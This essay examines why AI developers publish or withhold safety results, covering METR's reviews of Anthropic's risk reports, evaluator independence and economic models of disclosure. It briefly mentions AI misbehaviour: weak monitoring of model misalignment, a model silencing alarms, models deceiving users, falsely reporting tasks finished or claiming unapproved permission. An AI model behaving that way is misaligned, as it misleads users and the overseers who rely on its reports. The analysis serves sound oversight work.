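On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

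METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without revealing the examples, but readers still had to guess how much weaker the monitoring was.

This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI developer's published safety findings can look better than its full record. It is only one case, so it doesn't show that developers usually withhold unfavourable findings, and Anthropic may have left the examples out for security. Whatever the reason, a reader who saw only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

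The November assessment of research speed had much larger gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

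METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

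From the public evidence alone, a reader could conclude that research had barely sped up or that its speed had nearly tripled. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The removals therefore matter more than they would if the evidence had clearly pointed one way, because readers could not weigh it themselves and reach a different conclusion from METR's.

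Anthropic's reason is still a serious one. Competitors would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and a company that worries about the pace of AI has an additional reason not to publish it. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding findings that were merely embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether any were. It is also unclear how much METR could have published under the new arrangement, because the narrower categories include details of how models are built, which might cover some of the same material.

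That day METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators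 implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The numerical difference is tiny, but the public wording hid real doubt about which side of the line the company was on. Readers learned of this within about three months, without a leak, because Anthropic had shown an evaluator both versions and let it describe the difference.

### A government tester

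In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published accounts of incidents that had occurred during its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The institute also relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, but because it ran these tests itself, it had its own record of what happened. An evaluator that reads a company's files has to ask the company for each record and then for permission to publish it.

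A government is also harder to exclude. If a developer stopped cooperating with the institute after an unwelcome publication, ministers could respond with a law, whereas METR has no power to compel cooperation. But governments have their own reasons to withhold findings, as the unpublished American report on 139 ways around AI safeguards suggests.

### Whether access makes evaluators gentler

METR has supplied the best evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators publish. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed some emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stood by its substantive claims, and nothing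 suggests that it changed a finding. Publishing the earlier drafts that OpenAI saw would let others judge how much the wording softened.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

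METR has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything, so the accounting standard may be too strict for its past work. But Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges is right that METR has no comparable power, since bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't send them away.

METR can still be a meaningful check, though. It publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, its evidence in October and its wording in November, while depending on the company for access. These criticisms don't show what METR would have written if it had nothing to lose, but an evaluator that existed only for show would not have published them. However, Anthropic chose to give METR access, and developers that invite no outside evaluators avoid this kind of criticism altogether.

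Anthropic defends giving evaluators access in exchange for secrecy. It argues that some safety information would help criminals or is commercially sensitive, so without confidential reviews there would realistically be no outside review. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than a paid auditor would, but it is harder to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent while working on the company's laptops.

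Using several evaluators might help, because one that played down a problem would risk another reporting it. But a developer with several evaluators could more easily do without the harshest. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

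### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more specific proposal that month. In an essay that SE Gyges quotes, he suggested that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies.

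The accord's pledge, at least in Anthropic's summary, is much easier to keep. A company could keep it by partnering with an evaluator for two days, choosing the questions and reserving the right to remove anything non-public. OpenAI's original offer to METR in July was close to this arrangement, and the investigation became much more informative only because OpenAI agreed to extend it.

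## Why developers publish some results and withhold others

A developer decides which of its results the public sees, unless a law or a court requires disclosure. Economists have studied similar decisions since the early 1980s, mostly by sellers who know more about their product than buyers do. One of their first findings was that honest sellers should end up revealing everything, including bad news. AI developers don't, and the reasons the argument fails explain much about what they publish.

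### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, buyers should assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to print the exact number.

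The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose every model has a safety score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and outsiders can check any score a developer publishes. If nobody published, outsiders would assume that each model had the average score, 0.5. Developers with scores above 0.5 would then publish to show that their models were better. The unpublished scores would now average 0.25, so developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too, and so on until only a developer with the lowest possible score had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without leaks or any law except one against lying.

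In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data. He acknowledged that it depends on the strong assumption that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI company can verify that statement when the company makes it.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers can conclude only that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest one they heard. Few people read all 200 pages of a system card, so a developer could similarly choose its most favourable results for the summary or launch announcement.

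### When outsiders don't know who ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme of later research, that unravelling (where suspicion of silence leads everyone to disclose) fails when people can't prove that they have no evidence.

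To see how much stays hidden, suppose each developer has a test result with probability q, and outsiders don't know which developers have one. A developer without a result has to stay silent, while one with a result publishes it if the score is at least some threshold t.

Outsiders judge silent developers by the average of two groups. A share 1 − q of all developers has no result, and their models average 0.5. A share qt is hiding a result below t, and their models average t/2. A developer that scores exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so

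t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

and the solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

With q = 0.75, t is one-third. Out of 100 developers, 25 never ran the test. Of the 75 that did, the 50 with the best scores publish them and the other 25 don't. Outsiders see 50 silent developers and rate them all at one-third. That rating is too high for the developers hiding a result, whose true average is one-sixth, and too low for those that never ran the test.

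| Chance that a developer has a result | Scores withheld | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

Even if 99% of developers have run the test, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. This is a strong argument for a public register of safety tests, like the one for drug trials, because Grossman's reasoning applies again once outsiders know that every developer has a result.

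Outside evaluators could have a similar effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses letting them announce that they have reviewed a developer, with the purpose and dates of the review, but publish no findings. The paper suggests this could make developers more willing to take part. In Dye's model, however, everyone would learn from the announcement that findings exist, so a developer that said nothing about them would look bad. Some developers might refuse the review for that reason.

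### When publishing helps a rival

Unravelling can also fail when everyone knows that a developer has a result. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a cost, and managers withhold anything below a threshold that depends on that cost (Zhu, *Verrecchia (1983)*). Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, and call the threshold t. Silent developers are valued at their average, t/2, and a developer at the threshold gets t − 0.1 from publishing. These are equal at the threshold, so t is 0.2 and the worst fifth of results stays hidden. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling is still possible when the cost varies between companies, as long as it never exceeds the benefit of disclosing.

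The cost usually represents the harm from revealing information that competitors could use. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* cites studies that found companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and that managers sometimes refuse to answer analysts' questions about amounts, places and dates. Dye's explanation doesn't fit these cases, because everyone knows the managers have the information. It also doesn't fit METR's November report, from which Anthropic openly removed evidence that it said could speed up other developers.

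Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is often criticised for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the company knows. An AI developer with a big lead probably has more to lose from tipping off a rival than one that is behind. Ding (2026) builds a model on this difference in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In it, a laboratory finds that its AI system has a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research.

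Advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so they withhold warnings more often. In Ding's illustrative numbers, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. If real laboratories follow this pattern, the warnings most likely to be missing are about the most capable models, which is much more worrying than missing warnings about the least capable ones.

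A confidential channel to defenders could reduce the problem. When Ding adds one to the model, about 31% of the advanced laboratories report their finding in some way, and a public warning leads the rival to speed up 8% of the time instead of 61%. Paying laboratories to publish is riskier. A modest reward produces useful warnings, but a large one leads to so much racing that accidents become more likely than if nobody had given a warning.

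These percentages come from invented inputs, and the evidence that warnings speed up rivals is thin. Ding points out that OpenAI, by its own account, started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours concerned mathematics, and a safety warning might affect a rival differently. News of progress can also discourage a rival if the lead looks too big to close, which would give the leading laboratory an extra reason to publish.

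### Readers who trust silence too much

All these models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment with pairs of players. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

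Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If everyone had reasoned like Grossman's buyers, only senders with a 1 would have stayed silent, and receivers would always have answered silence with a guess of 1. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to be more trusting withheld more.

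Developers can hide many poor results even when readers are only moderately trusting. Suppose everyone knows that all developers have run the safety test, but half of readers treat silence as no news and assume a score of 0.5. The other half correctly infer how low the withheld scores are likely to be. A silent developer's average rating is then one-third, so developers withhold the worst third of results. Dye's model with q = 0.75 gives the same answer for a different reason, so the number of missing results isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

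Professional investors and regulators are probably more suspicious than the receivers in a laboratory game. But those receivers learned to be sceptical from feedback that is largely missing for AI, because outsiders seldom find out what a developer withheld.

### Customers, lawyers and investors

A developer might withhold a bad result to protect sales. A company choosing an AI agent to manage its files would want to know how often the agent deletes the wrong ones or claims approval that the user never gave. Dye defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could alter a company's future earnings, and many safety results fit that definition even if competitors can learn nothing from them.

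Lawyers have their own reasons to prefer silence. A published test result can strengthen a lawsuit over harm from a product by proving that the company knew of the danger. It can also prompt questions from regulators. But hiding a problem can be expensive too. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into how it handled complaints that its cars accelerated by themselves. If companies expected such penalties whenever they hid bad news, their silence would suggest that they had none to hide. Penalties for AI developers are much smaller so far, at least under the new state laws.

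Legal privilege can keep a finding out of court as well as out of the press. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are generally privileged if their purpose is legal advice, so an opponent in a lawsuit can't demand them. The privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts. If a Larkfield tester emails a lawyer about the model that silences alarms, the email may be privileged, but attaching the original test logs doesn't make them privileged. A review that lawyers commission because they expect a lawsuit may have further protection.

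A company that publishes part of a legally privileged review may lose privilege over related parts. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to withhold even a reassuring conclusion. Outsiders don't know how much AI safety testing goes through lawyers.

A planned share listing gives a developer reasons both to withhold test results and to publish them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. An alarming result could damage both efforts. But American securities law requires a company to describe its material risks when it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important.

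OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, so companies planning a listing don't always withhold bad news. The announcement may even have impressed investors, because it showed how capable the model was. Anthropic went public later in the autumn, but nobody has shown that either company changed what it published because of a listing.

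### Findings that could teach an attack

The best justification for withholding a result is that publishing it would help someone do harm. A strong example comes from a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

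The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the affected systems with newer ones. The companies said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

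In this case, the warning is easy to separate from the dangerous details. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, but a criminal or hostile government would find the method extremely useful. Publishing the method now would expose every organisation that has not yet switched. If two well-prepared companies need until 2027, many others will need longer.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports this explanation. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks the company found with its Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic therefore described harmless attacks but withheld dangerous ones, as one would expect if it was mainly worried about misuse.

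However, telling the public only part of what was known caused confusion. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, the US National Security Agency called on 2 December for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, it joined other officials in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors guessed. The joint statement, issued three days later, was partly an attempt to calm people.

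The case for withholding the dates is weaker. Without them, nobody outside the companies can check their statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly. Dates might help an outsider guess which model found the weaknesses and how difficult that was. But the secrecy may not last long anyway, because if two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI hint at this in their statement, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

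Few safety results are as dangerous to publish as an attack on encryption. A developer that finds its model deceiving users could usually publish how often this happens without helping anyone misuse the model. Claims that results like these must be withheld for security reasons deserve much more suspicion.

### Why a developer might publish bad news

Companies disclose bad news much more often than the simple models predict, according to a 2020 study cited by Smith that compared the models with real earnings forecasts. One explanation is that the models assume managers care only about the short-term share price. Managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay.

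A reputation for candour may be especially useful to an AI developer, because its customers and regulators can check so little for themselves. If a company has published embarrassing results before, people have more reason to believe its favourable ones.

A developer that wants industry-wide limits on AI development also has a political reason to publish bad results, because they can show how dangerous the technology is. This applies whether the developer is sincerely worried or hopes the limits will hold back its rivals. Mills reports that Sam Altman called a proposal for such limits by OpenAI's chief scientist "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

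Some alarming results are also good publicity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders fix the flaws. The announcement warned the public, but it also advertised a powerful product. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. He is hardly neutral, since he runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model.

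Publishing a low score can also leave a developer with a worse rating than a silent rival. In the example with q = 0.75, readers give a developer that publishes a score of 0.2 a rating of 0.2, but they give a rival that never ran the test a rating of one-third, even though the rival's model might be just as dangerous. A developer that expects this could avoid it by testing less. The models above leave out that possibility because they treat q as fixed.

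If readers are sensible, developers gain nothing on average by withholding results. In the same example, the 50 developers that publish average two-thirds and the 50 silent ones get one-third, so the overall average is 0.5, the same as if all 75 results were public. Developers with bad results gain from withholding only what those with no result lose. A developer that promised in advance to publish everything would therefore lose nothing on average, provided that publishing was free and readers were suspicious enough of silence. The experiment suggests that many readers wouldn't be suspicious enough, which may partly explain why such promises are rare.

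*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 developers' policies at the end of 2025 and scored their commitments to share test results from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, while OpenAI scored 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. OpenAI had not committed to alerting anyone if a model reached its "critical" level, but it announced that Astra had reached that level. All 12 developers scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, though Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR goes some way towards this.

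### How to tell the motives apart

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its stated reason may not be the main one. But each motive would lead it to withhold different results and to release them at different times.

| Main motive | Results most likely to be missing | When they would probably come out |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and sales | Embarrassing failures, even if attackers and rivals can't use them | After a leak or outside discovery |
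| Lawsuits and privilege | Evidence of harm to users, and good results from reviews run by lawyers | When a court orders it |
| Share listing | Bad news in the months before the sale | After the sale |
| Competition | Signs of how a model works or how fast research is moving, good or bad | When rivals catch up |
| Misuse | Methods of attack, but not the warning itself | When defenders have fixed the problem |

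A delay alone does not show why a company held back a result. Zhu notes that disclosure may do less competitive harm over time, which would lead a company to publish later, but that managers also delay bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it.

Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential logs of every evaluation, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. If a new law made reporting compulsory and published results suddenly looked much worse, that would probably mean developers had been withholding bad ones. This before-and-after comparison would be less reliable if developers responded to the law by running fewer or easier tests.

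Results with little value to attackers or rivals, such as how often a model falsely tells a customer that it has finished a task, would reveal the most about why developers withhold findings. If the logs showed that developers published nearly all of the good results of this kind and few of the bad ones, neither security nor competition would be a convincing excuse. Their stated reasons would deserve much more trust if they published good and bad results at similar rates but withheld dangerous methods until defenders had fixed the problem.
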